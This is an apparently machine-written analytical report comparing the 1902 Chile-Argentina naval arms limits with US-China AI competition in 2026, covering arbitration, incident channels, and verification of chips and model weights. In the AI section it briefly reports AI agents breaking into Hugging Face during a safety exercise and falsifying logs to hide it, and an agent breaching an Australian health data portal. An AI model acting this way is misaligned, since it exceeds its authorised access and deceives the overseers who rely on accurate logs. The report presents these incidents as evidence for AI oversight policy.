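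Lacoste gives much of the credit to the peace party in Buenos Aires, and especially to former president Mitre, who defeated Zeballos over the pacts. According to Heinsfeld, this party included Carlos Pellegrini and importers and exporters, who feared that a war would hurt business. They also saw no reason to hurry, because they expected Argentina to grow so rich that Chile would stop being a problem. The historian Gustavo Ferrari, whom Páramo de Isleño cites, sees a longer tradition of pacifism behind the pacts. In his view, Argentina was willing to accept unlimited arbitration even at the risk of losing territory.

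The terms of the naval convention suggest another explanation, that the limits were easy to monitor and cheap to keep. European yards were building the ships, so neither country could hide a new battleship, and both could hope to recover their money by selling the ones they gave up.

Nono and Brown argue that Argentina's weapons produced the peace. Brazil's minister in Buenos Aires, Gonçalves Pereira, similarly concluded from the local newspapers that *La Prensa*'s campaign for more arms, which began in 1895, had helped to prevent a war. Garay objects that General Riccheri, who bought many of the weapons, wanted war. This does not quite answer the argument, because weapons bought for a war can still deter one. The crisis of 1898 is a better objection, since the cruisers Argentina was about to receive gave Chile's envoy a reason to recommend fighting at once.

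### What had changed since 1898

Between September 1898 and March 1899, Chile and Argentina sent their southern border dispute to arbitration and settled the Puna de Atacama dispute, and their presidents met. A Brazilian diplomat quoted by Heinsfeld thought the meeting had opened an era of real concord, but by the end of 1901 both countries were buying large warships again.

Arbitration alone did not stop the race. It may even have made the quarrel worse for a while, as the dispute over Chile's mountain paths suggests. By May 1902 both governments expected an award that year, which made it safer to stop buying ships because they would soon know where the border ran. This may have helped, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the limits were to last for years after the award.

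Lack of money had not stopped the race before. Argentina bought two more cruisers after the shortage of late 1896 that Bóveda describes. In mid-1898 Chile's finance minister, Zañartu, admitted that he could not raise a loan in Europe. According to Garay, Zañartu borrowed £400,000 from the Bank of Tarapacá and described it as a domestic operation to avoid ruining Chile's credit abroad. Three years later Chile was again looking for cruisers at any price. In June 1901 Roca's government tried to merge its foreign debts into a single loan, partly to prepare for new borrowing, but dropped the plan after protests in Buenos Aires. It still ordered the *Rivadavia* and *Moreno* that December.

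A narrower version of the explanation holds. Argentina was short of money in 1896 and Chile in 1898, but in 1902 both were. If only one government is short of money, it has little to offer its rival, which can keep building and win. When both are short, each has a reason to accept a halt.

A change of leaders does not explain the difference. Roca was president of Argentina when he met Errázuriz at the Strait, when his government ordered the *Rivadavia* and *Moreno*, and when it signed the pacts. In Chile, Riesco's cabinet decided to buy six cruisers just under six months before it agreed not to buy any. The peace party's influence in Buenos Aires therefore did not stop Argentina from buying heavily, at least while Chile was buying too.

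Britain's interests had hardly changed either. In 1898 it was already a lender, a trading partner, a builder of Chilean warships and the chosen arbitrator. In 1902 it added its good offices on the fleets, so British diplomacy is a plausible reason for the timing of the naval convention. British wealth and trade explain it poorly because they had been present throughout the race. Britain also had no leverage over the yard in Genoa that was building Argentina's cruisers.

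Two other things were new. One was the exchange over the Pacific, which the agreements of 1898 and 1899 lacked. In late 1895, after Chile and Argentina signed a protocol to speed up the marking of the border, people were calling it a sure pledge of peace. Brazil's minister in Santiago, Cavalcanti de Lacerda, reported that it still needed a second agreement to limit arms, and that the Pacific dispute over Tacna and Arica could help keep the armed peace going. He wrote this more than six years before the pacts, so he did not have the benefit of hindsight.

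The other was the number of large ships each government was expecting. In August 1898, only Argentina would have lost anything if both had given up the ships they were expecting. In May 1902 each had two to give up, which made an equal bargain much easier to find.

### What the free hand was worth

Since 1884, Chile had been trying to turn its truce with Bolivia into a peace. The two countries signed a final treaty on 20 October 1904, less than two and a half years after the pacts. *Chargé Ames to the Secretary of State* (Ames, 1905) includes an English translation.

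Bolivia recognised its former coast as Chile's "absolutely and in perpetuo". In a further agreement that November, it confirmed that this included the land between the 23rd and 24th parallels, from the sea to the Argentine border. Chile agreed in return to:

- build a railway from the port of Arica to the plateau of La Paz, and hand over the Bolivian section fifteen years after finishing the line;
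- guarantee investors in other Bolivian railways a return of up to 5 per cent;
- pay Bolivia £300,000 in cash;
- pay 6.5 million gold pesos towards debts that Bolivia owed to mining companies and other creditors;
- give Bolivian trade free passage through Chilean territory and ports for ever.

Chile capped its spending on the guarantees and the Bolivian section of the railway at £1,700,000. The 6.5 million pesos, at the treaty's rate of 18 pence each, came to £487,500. These sums and the cash payment brought the most Chile could owe to about £2.49 million, apart from the cost of the railway on its own side of the border. Britain had paid £2,432,000 for Chile's two battleships ten months earlier. Much of the railway spending would be spread over thirty years, so the sums are not strictly equal. Still, Chile was willing to commit roughly the price of two battleships for secure title to the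 coast.

The Chilean press had blamed Argentina for the lack of a treaty with Bolivia. *El Heraldo* claimed that the Argentine government had sent a distinguished statesman to La Paz solely to obstruct the talks. This is a hostile newspaper's account of Argentina's motives, but Argentina's acquisition of the Puna had certainly upset the negotiations in the 1890s. After May 1902 an Argentine government could not have obstructed them without breaking its word, and Bolivia had to bargain without hope of an Argentine ally.

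Chile's foreign minister, Emilio Bello Codesido, who had opposed compulsory arbitration at the conference in Mexico, signed the treaty with Bolivia. In it he agreed to submit every dispute about the treaty's meaning or execution to the German emperor. Chile had apparently become more relaxed about arbitration now that its title to the coast was safe.

Bolivia had other reasons to settle in 1904. In November 1903 it had given up the rubber-producing region of Acre to Brazil after an armed struggle there, so it was in no position to keep a second large dispute open. It also badly needed railways and an outlet for its trade, and Chile was offering both. The treaty shows that Chile made good use of its freedom to act, but Bolivia might have signed even without it.

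Chile had less success with Peru. The two countries did not divide Tacna and Arica until 1929, so Argentina's absence was not enough to produce a settlement when Chile and its neighbour could not agree on terms. But the railway Chile had promised Bolivia ended at the port of Arica, so Chile was committing money to a place it might still lose to Peru. The risk would have been much larger if Argentina had been free to support Peru's claim.

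The free hand gave Chile a reason both to sign the naval convention and to comply with it. The two governments had attached Argentina's promise to the arbitration treaty, so a Chilean breach of the naval limits would not have legally released Argentina from that promise. But a breach would have strengthened politicians like Zeballos, who thought the promise was a mistake. Until at least October 1904, Chile had more to lose from a quarrel with Argentina than to gain from an extra cruiser.

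### Why the great powers failed at The Hague

Lacoste contrasts the pacts with the Hague peace conference of 1899, where delegates from 26 countries talked for ten weeks without agreeing to limit arms. He thinks the rulers of Germany and France regarded such commitments as an unacceptable loss of sovereignty, while those of Chile and Argentina had the sense to accept them. He argues that Europe thereby missed its great opportunity to avoid the First World War.

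He goes too far in calling the conference a complete failure, because the delegates set up the Permanent Court of Arbitration, although no government had to use it. South American politicians did care about sovereignty. The five Chilean deputies who opposed the pacts made the same objection, but the majority outvoted them.

Europe also had no arbitrator to decide who owned Alsace and Lorraine. Germany had decided in 1896, by Lacoste's account, to build a first-class navy, and a freeze would have kept it behind Britain. Chile and Argentina were close enough in strength that each could stop building without accepting a clearly weaker position.

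Russia's proposal also favored Russia. As Lacoste points out, the country had more men than its rivals but less industry, so it stood to benefit if they stopped buying new weapons. The other governments therefore had reason to be suspicious.

The great powers also lacked the pressures that Chile and Argentina felt in 1902. At the conference, the German military delegate, Colonel Gross von Schwarzhoff, denied that arms spending was crushing his people and said that Germany's wealth was growing. The leading powers built most of their own warships, so a limit would have taken work from their yards and been harder to check. There was also no stronger country to offer help and hold the unfinished ships.

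The Chilean jurist Alejandro Álvarez wrote in 1911 that the naval convention had been cited as an example for international politics at the second Hague conference in 1907. Heinsfeld quotes him with approval. But the delegates only recommended further study of arms limits. Their governments lacked most of the conditions behind the Chilean and Argentine agreement, so admiring it did not help them.

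### Why Argentina and Brazil failed in 1908

By 1908 Argentina's borders with Chile and Brazil were both settled. The American president, Grover Cleveland, had decided the dispute with Brazil over the Misiones region in 1895. Argentina and Brazil still began a naval race, so a settled border does not guarantee that two countries will limit their fleets.

The peace party helped to prevent a war, but it did not stop Argentina from buying new battleships. Lacoste counts 1908 as a second victory for Mitre, who had died in 1906, over Zeballos, because the supporters of Mitre and Roca refused to fund the weapons Zeballos wanted against Brazil. Congress approved the battleships in December 1908, after Zeballos had left office.

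Foreign yards also built the South American dreadnoughts, and Brazil later sold one to the Ottoman Empire. If foreign construction and good resale value were enough to produce an agreement, the South American governments should have reached another one. These features seem to make agreed limits easier to keep, but they do not give governments a reason to agree.

Argentina and Brazil would have found it difficult to agree on separate spheres of influence because both cared about the River Plate. Brazil could not easily promise to leave that area to Argentina while building ships that could reach it. Chile and Argentina, by contrast, faced different oceans, and the northern disputes mattered far more to Chile.

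The table compares the four cases.

| | Chile and Argentina, 1898–99 | European powers, 1899 | Chile and Argentina, May 1902 | Argentina and Brazil, 1908 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Chile could not borrow in Europe | Germany denied any strain | Both short | Both able to pay for dreadnoughts |
| Main territorial dispute | Sent to arbitration | Alsace and Lorraine unsettled | Award expected that year | Settled in 1895 |
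| Promise to stay out of the other's disputes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Outside help or pressure on ships | None known | None | Britain | The United States, in 1906 |
| Large ships on order | Argentina's only | Mostly in the powers' own yards | Two each | Brazil's only |
| Limits on fleets | No | No | Yes | No |

May 1902 was the only time when both sides were short of money, both had large ships on order, and a promise about the Pacific was on offer. Because these three conditions appeared together, we cannot tell from the comparison which mattered most, or whether two would have been enough. The comparison does weaken the claim that arbitration of the border produced the naval limits. The American attempt to restrain Brazil also suggests that outside pressure achieves little when a government has the money and wants the ships.

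The border award explains the long peace better than it explains the naval limits. Both countries later bought dreadnoughts, but they did not return to the crises of 1898 and 1901. A larger navy on either side was much less alarming where both had accepted an arbitrator's line. The worst danger came from islands that the 1902 award had not covered. In 1915 Zeballos began a newspaper campaign for Picton, Nueva and Lennox, although Chilean settlers had lived there for more than twenty years. The dispute he stirred up almost led to war in 1978.

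### Had exhaustion already made the peace?

A sceptic could argue that Chile and Argentina had to make peace anyway, and that the pacts merely recorded a decision the bankers and finance ministers had already made. Both countries had spent more than they could comfortably afford, their lenders were worried, and each knew the other was in difficulty.

The years after 1902 fit this view quite well. Neither government used the notice clause, Argentina laid up more ships than it had to, and Chile was short of money again by 1907. The limits may therefore have ruled out only purchases that neither country would have made anyway.

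The four ships under construction are the main difficulty for the sceptic. Both governments had found the money to order them, and the yards finished them. Without an agreement, the ships would probably have joined the two fleets in 1903 and 1904. Either government could have sold its pair to save money, but it would have been weaker if the other had kept its own. This was still a worry in November 1903, when *El Mercurio* of Valparaíso, cited by Garay, repeated a rumour that the Argentine navy minister did not want to hand over his country's cruisers until Chile had sold its battleships. Two poor governments could both want to stop and still be afraid to go first. The naval convention solved that problem, together with the later agreement to leave the ships in British hands until both governments consented to their release.

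Lack of money could also have led to war. A historian quoted by Lacoste writes that by early 1902 the armed peace had become so expensive that some people thought fighting might cost less. A government that expected to run out of money before its rival had a reason to use its fleet while it still could.

Chile's unsuccessful proposal of July 1914 for a naval limit with Argentina and Brazil is another reason to doubt that a shortage of money alone explains the settlement. The Chilean foreign minister cited the difficult finances of all three countries as a reason for the limit. He may have exaggerated, since he was trying to persuade Brazil, and the war in Europe soon changed everyone's plans. But if all three countries were short of money, that was not enough even to get them to negotiate.

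Exhaustion is still the best explanation of why both governments wanted to stop in 1902. It explains much less well how they managed to stop, or why Argentina gave no notice of new ships in 1906, when newspapers were already reporting its plans for battleships. It is also hard to separate from British influence, because the lending banks that Garay described both feared a default and pressed London to act. The shortage of credit and the pressure from Britain were therefore partly the same thing.

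The negotiations offer some evidence, which the dates cannot, that money was not all that mattered. Terry and Vergara Donoso had the most trouble with the wording on Peru and Bolivia, and they had to revise it in July to reassure their critics. Even a government that has to settle will haggle over the terms, but if money had been the only concern, Chile could have accepted the naval limits and left the Pacific out of the pacts.

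## What arbitration and settling disputes could do in AI competition

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to talk regularly about the risks of AI, while continuing to compete to build the most capable systems. They lack most of what helped Chile and Argentina end their naval race in 1902. Neither is short of money, they have no common arbitrator, and they could not hand back much of what they are competing for. Parts of the 1902 settlement could still help, mainly with smaller disputes around the competition. None of the officials and researchers mentioned below was writing about the Pactos de Mayo, so every comparison with 1902 is this report's inference.

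### The two governments

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Before the first meeting, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) supported putting AI on the agenda because people could misuse a model built in either country to do catastrophic harm anywhere. It acknowledged that former American officials were sceptical of such talks. Afterwards, Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

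The AI dialogue met once before the presidents announced it. That session took place during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led it. At the end of Xi's state visit in late September, the governments announced that the dialogue would continue and that they would set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) prints the two statements together. They are nearly identical, except that the American one refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind.

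On 10 November Bessent said the United States and China would share testing methods and create a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The next session was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. At the start of December, neither government appeared to have announced that the session had taken place.

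Trump and Xi also discussed military AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed AI should not act on its own in major military operations. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that neither government put this in a written statement. They would still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human involvement is enough. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Chile and Argentina also left a key term undefined when they signed, but they had a deadline and an arbitrator to fall back on.

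Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American government tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced AI chips in overseas data centres, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* says the incident channel was agreed in principle, but its scope and operation were still unclear. Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, thought summits were valuable when they built institutions that could handle disputes without the presidents. The 1902 arbitration treaty did this, because either government could invoke it alone and it bound their successors.

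### The companies

Unlike the shipyards of 1902, which did not care which navy was ahead, AI companies care who leads because they compete with one another. Each has reason to fear slowing down alone. In February 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, dropped a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

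Seven months later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed independent evaluators inside the companies, a coordinated pace across the industry, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same, the Indian news agency ANI (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down, although his own company had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. Anthropic and OpenAI had therefore promised to admit outside evaluators but had not agreed on a pace of development.

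On 29 September Trump and six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, and no Chinese company signed it, so a company that follows it still has to worry about rivals that do not.

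Companies would have trouble going further by themselves. Competition law may discourage rivals from agreeing to slow down, and an American company has no standing to negotiate with China. A limit on pace like the one Chile and Argentina placed on their navies would probably require the American and Chinese governments to agree.

### Who could decide, and who could check

Washington and Beijing do not want the same third party. When asked in September whether talks with the United States were enough to govern AI worldwide, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation", which presumably includes regulation by the UN.

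Neither China nor the United States has a good record of accepting the authority of outside judges. China took no part in the arbitration that the Philippines brought over the South China Sea, and rejected the award in 2016. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's authority in the 1980s, after Nicaragua had sued it. In December 2022 China complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) about American export controls on chips, and the United States replied that the WTO was not the place to judge matters of national security.

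Britain could arbitrate in 1902 partly because it was stronger than both Chile and Argentina and did business with both. No country today is in that position with the United States and China. A smaller country could still help the two negotiate.

A few suppliers are in a position somewhat like that of the European shipyards. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips. The Dutch government has shown some independence from Washington. El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Egyptian report based on the South China Morning Post, describes a meeting in Beijing between the Dutch and Chinese foreign ministers, who issued a joint statement supporting international rules for military AI. The Dutch minister said export controls were his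 own country's decision and opposed an American bill to tighten restrictions on sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

But the yards withheld ships from both navies under the convention, while chip controls restrict one competitor to help the other. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* identifies the H200, made by the American company Nvidia, as the most advanced chip that China may buy. China could hardly regard these controls as neutral. To play Britain's part, the suppliers would have to withhold chips from American companies too, if the two governments agreed on a limit. The suppliers may also lose influence over time. Chile and Argentina never built a naval industry that could replace Armstrong or Ansaldo, but Bessent says that China has ordered few H200s because it is developing its own chips, although he thinks it is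 many years behind.

Financiers are not calling a halt either. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77 per cent more than the year before (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). Argentina and Chile reached a bargain only when both were short of money. If investors lost confidence in AI, American companies might welcome a limit, but the Chinese government could still pay for its own programme.

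The embedded evaluators are more useful as an example of verification. Someone working inside an AI company could learn which models it was training and how they behaved in tests, a closer view than diplomats had of the disarmed ships in 1903. But evaluators invited by a company cannot hold back a model as Britain held the unfinished ships, and China has no reason to rely on evaluators chosen by American companies. Each government would need people it trusted in the other country's laboratories, and those people could also learn how to copy what they saw.

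### Is there a border to settle?

The dispute over Taiwan looks most like the one over the Andean border, because it concerns territory and the island makes the chips on which much of the competition depends. Xi called it "the most important issue" between China and the United States in May, according to clawdbytes (2026), an online news summary. The source is weak, but the quote fits Beijing's long-standing position. China claims Taiwan as part of its territory and treats the question as an internal matter, so it will not let a foreign court decide it. A tribunal also could not divide an island with its own elected government and more than 23 million people the way Edward VII's tribunal divided thinly settled valleys.

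Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that they should manage the differences they could not yet resolve, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai*. Their armed forces already do this at sea, and officers met in Shanghai that week to review rules for encounters between ships and aircraft. The rules make it less likely that a collision will start a fight, though they do not settle who owns anything. In September the two governments had also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

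Export controls are easier to bargain over because the United States can adjust them in many ways. It can limit how powerful a chip China may buy, how many it may buy, and who may rent computing power abroad. The November rule tightened the controls by restricting remote access. In a 1 December statement reported by 世界新聞網's *美政府示警投資風險 北京：惡意干涉中國內政*, China's commerce ministry complained about this rule, limits on American investment, and sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups over alleged theft of trade secrets.

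The United States could in principle relax some of these measures in return for Chinese commitments on testing or security. But Washington sees its lead in chips as a way to stay ahead in AI, so it would be giving up part of what it most wants to keep. Argentina's promise to stay out of the Pacific was an easier concession because Roca's government gave up so little by making it. A comparable concession is hard to find in the present dispute. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship would allow, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

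Outsiders could be more useful in establishing facts. A tribunal can examine whether one company stole another's trade secrets, as courts already do. It could also investigate a break-in by one country's AI system into computers in the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks unauthorised access by an autonomous agent is a likely reason to use the incident channel. He says each government would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they notify each other, and would probably need technical staff.

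Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. The country affected may not be able to tell which has happened. Britain and Russia faced a similar problem in October 1904, when Russian warships on their way to fight Japan fired on British trawlers near the Dogger Bank in the North Sea. The Russians said they had seen Japanese torpedo boats. War seemed possible, but the two governments asked an international commission of admirals to establish the facts, under a procedure adopted at The Hague in 1899. The commission found that there had been no torpedo boats, and Russia paid compensation.

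A similar commission for AI would need records from the company concerned and would have to check their accuracy. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise in 2026 and tried to conceal their activity by falsifying logs.

### A prize that neither side can share

Chile and Argentina could each take part of the disputed land. Compromise is much harder for rivals who believe AI competition is winner-take-all, meaning that whoever first reaches a certain capability will gain a lasting and decisive advantage. Trump expressed this belief on 20 November when he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", according to *Bessent*, Frudd's (2026) report for The Epoch Times.

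*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) explains why rivals sometimes fight when a bargain would leave both better off. Suppose, for illustration, that countries A and B are competing for a prize worth 100 to each. Both think A has a 60 per cent chance of winning, and each would lose 10 by competing, whoever won. A can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from the contest, and B can expect 40 − 10 = 30. Any division that gives A between 50 and 70 is at least as good for both as competing. If the prize were land, an arbitrator could give A 58 and B 42, the proportions of the 1902 award, and both would have reason to obey.

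If the whole prize has to go to one side, the loser in arbitration would get nothing, so it would do better to ignore the decision and compete.

Fearon thought that few prizes were truly indivisible, because the winner can usually compensate the loser. A could keep the capability and give B 35, which leaves A with 65. In AI, the winner might give the loser access to its systems or a share of the income from them. But B would have to trust A to keep compensating it after A had gained its decisive advantage, and no court could make A do so. Fearon called this a commitment problem. Chile had a milder version of it in 1978, when it held a valid award that it could not enforce. If two governments both believed that the winner would take all, they would need an agreement that stopped either from gaining such an advantage first, and they would need it before one of them was close.

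Overconfidence makes agreement harder still. If A thinks its chance of winning is 70 per cent and B thinks its own is 60, A will want at least 60 per cent of the prize and B at least 50, which adds up to more than the whole. Trump says the United States is far ahead, while McGuire thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up. An outside body that tested both countries' systems might bring the two estimates closer together.

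Better information could also do harm. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race in which each team can move faster by taking fewer precautions. In the model, the danger increases when teams know more about one another's capabilities. A team that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to skip precautions than one that is guessing.

### Counting ships and counting AI

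The naval convention dealt with warships, which anyone could count and their owners could sell. AI capability depends on things that are much harder to limit, including computing power, the methods developers use to train models, and model weights (the numbers a model acquires in training and needs to work).

| | Can a rival count it from outside? | Can its owner give it up for good? |
|---|---|---|
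| Warship | Yes | Yes, by selling it |
| Computing power | Partly | Yes, by selling or destroying the chips |
| Model weights | No | Only by deleting every copy |
| Algorithms | No | No |

Computing power is the part of AI competition most like a fleet. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity*, by the research group Epoch AI (2026), put the largest operating centre at about 946 megawatts, and a building that uses that much electricity is hard to hide. But a Chinese company can rent chips in another country, which is why the American government restricted remote access. A count of data centres inside China would miss that capacity.

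Weights are far easier to move. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. A developer that sells a model's weights can also keep a copy. A country that gave up chips could sell them, as Chile sold its battleships, but it would still know how to train a model even if it sold that knowledge to others.

That knowledge also weakens any fixed limit on chips. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that better methods had halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, after eighteen months the same chips could do work that had needed about 4.8 times as many. Two countries could keep equal numbers of chips while one moved well ahead. The navies of 1902 had a smaller version of this problem, because equal tonnage did not mean equal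 guns.

### Proposals for limits and checks

Researchers have suggested ways to check how a rival uses its chips without seeing its secrets. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) describes one scheme, in which each chip occasionally records a digital fingerprint of the model weights it is working on. The developer later gives inspectors a record of the training, and the inspectors repeat small samples of it to check that the results match the fingerprints. A developer who had secretly trained a larger model would have to explain why some chips' fingerprints did not fit the record.

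*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six separate approaches to verification. One uses security features built into the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three depend on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The approaches overlap, so a government that defeated one could still be caught by another. But engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test much of the equipment. In 1903, by contrast, Chile and Argentina could check the most important limits with methods they already had.

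*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt dangerous advances. Governments would limit the computing power used to train any model, track chips and inspect their use. They would also ban some research, since better methods would otherwise make the limit on computing power useless. This goes much further than the naval convention, which did not restrict improvements in ship design. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

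*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025), relies on threats instead of inspection. It predicts that rivals would sabotage any state trying to gain sole control of superintelligence, beginning with cyberattacks and possibly going as far as strikes on data centres. The prospect of sabotage might lead states to hold back. But a government could mistake an ordinary project for a bid for dominance, or it could decide to strike while it still had the chance, much as Chile's envoy in Buenos Aires advised in 1898.

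Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, warned in November 2026 that people could lose control of much more capable systems. Yassamin Ansari, a member of Congress, responded by calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. The current US-China talks aim at much less. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri suggests that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Such an agreement would set a common standard of care and leave both countries free to compete.

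### What eighteen months' notice would mean

The eighteen months in the notice clause roughly matched the time a shipyard needed to build a large ship. AI can change much more in that time. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates by other groups put the doubling time closer to four months. Over eighteen months, the slower rate would multiply the length by about 23 and the faster by about 70. The trend may not last, and METR considers its measurements of the longest tasks unreliable, so neither figure is a forecast.

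OpenAI's safety ratings are another guide to how quickly AI advances. In February 2026 it treated a new model as "High" in its ability to assist cyberattacks, the first time it had done so at launch. On 1 September it placed another model, GPT-6 Astra, in the next category up, "Critical". An eighteen-month notice period triggered by the first launch would have lasted until August 2027.

A long notice period could still suit data centres, which take many months to build and connect to a power supply. It would be hard to apply to models, because a developer often discovers what a model can do only by training and testing it, whereas a navy knew from the drawings what guns a ship would carry. A few weeks' notice before release, with test results, might be more useful for models. That could give a rival time to repair weaknesses in its own computers, but not to build an equal model. The incident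 channel would give even less warning, because governments would use it only after something had gone wrong.

### Countries and developers outside an agreement

An AI limit agreed by the United States and China would at first be less vulnerable to outsiders than the naval convention was to Brazil. Trump says no other country is close to the two of them. Brazil needed only money and a British shipyard in 1907, while a third country that wanted to catch up in AI would need advanced chips from a small number of suppliers.

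Open-weight developers, who publish their models' weights so that anyone can download and run them, are a more immediate difficulty. Some of the best are Chinese. SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (September 2026) reported that Xiaomi claimed its new model scored 46.3 on an index of general ability. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the same index that month with a score of 58.

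Beijing could order Xiaomi to stop publishing such models, but it could not recall the copies people already had. An agreement that took years to negotiate might therefore try to restrict abilities already in circulation. Bessent also worries about these models, because he says attackers are using them. He calls Chinese models dangerous and thinks the best defence is for American companies to stay ahead.

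Other countries would also want a say in an agreement that affected them. Australia has reported that an OpenAI agent broke into one of its government health data portals, so an incident channel between the United States and China would not cover everyone at risk. Negotiating through the United Nations, as China prefers, would include these countries. But the later attempts to include Brazil in a naval limit suggest that each new participant adds interests to reconcile, and the United States and China already find it hard to agree.

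### Those who prefer to race, and those who see no race

Lawder reports in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that Bessent does not think the two countries would be discussing AI if China were ahead. Bessent wants to establish American practices first and then spread them around the world. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a related argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that a lead of a year or two would give the United States time to stop and deal with a safety problem, but a lead of only weeks would not.

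This argument has some force, because a country with a rival just behind it has little room for caution. But it holds only if the lead lasts and the leader uses that lead to slow down. Neither Chile nor Argentina kept its naval lead for long, and the prospect of losing it was a reason to fight. If China expects to catch up, it has little reason to accept permanent rules that suit the country now ahead.

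Others doubt that "arms race" is the right description. Paul Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) argued that AI is a general-purpose technology and that military spending on it did not meet the usual definition of an arms race. Scharre still thought that competition could lead governments to use AI systems before they are safe. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) questioned the evidence that China was racing towards superintelligence, and warned that talk of a race could help to start one. The Chilean newspaper that described each country's fear of the other in the 1890s had made a similar observation.

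Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) argue more directly against the winner-take-all belief in *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change the economy gradually, as people and organisations learn to use it, so being first to invent a system matters less than using it well. If they are right, the country in second place still gains a great deal, and the United States and China have far more to divide than people who expect a single winner think. Their argument is about how quickly people put AI to use, so the rapid rise in AI test scores since they wrote does not refute it.

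Countries also give up more by limiting AI, because it has so many uses. Chile could fight or threaten with a battleship, or sell it, but a country that limits its computing power may also lose medical research, software and income that have nothing to do with its rival. Governments would therefore be more likely to accept limits on particular uses, such as a ban on launching a major military operation without a human decision, than equal limits on total computing power. But limits on particular uses are harder to verify, because the same chips, and often the same model, can be used for both permitted and forbidden purposes.
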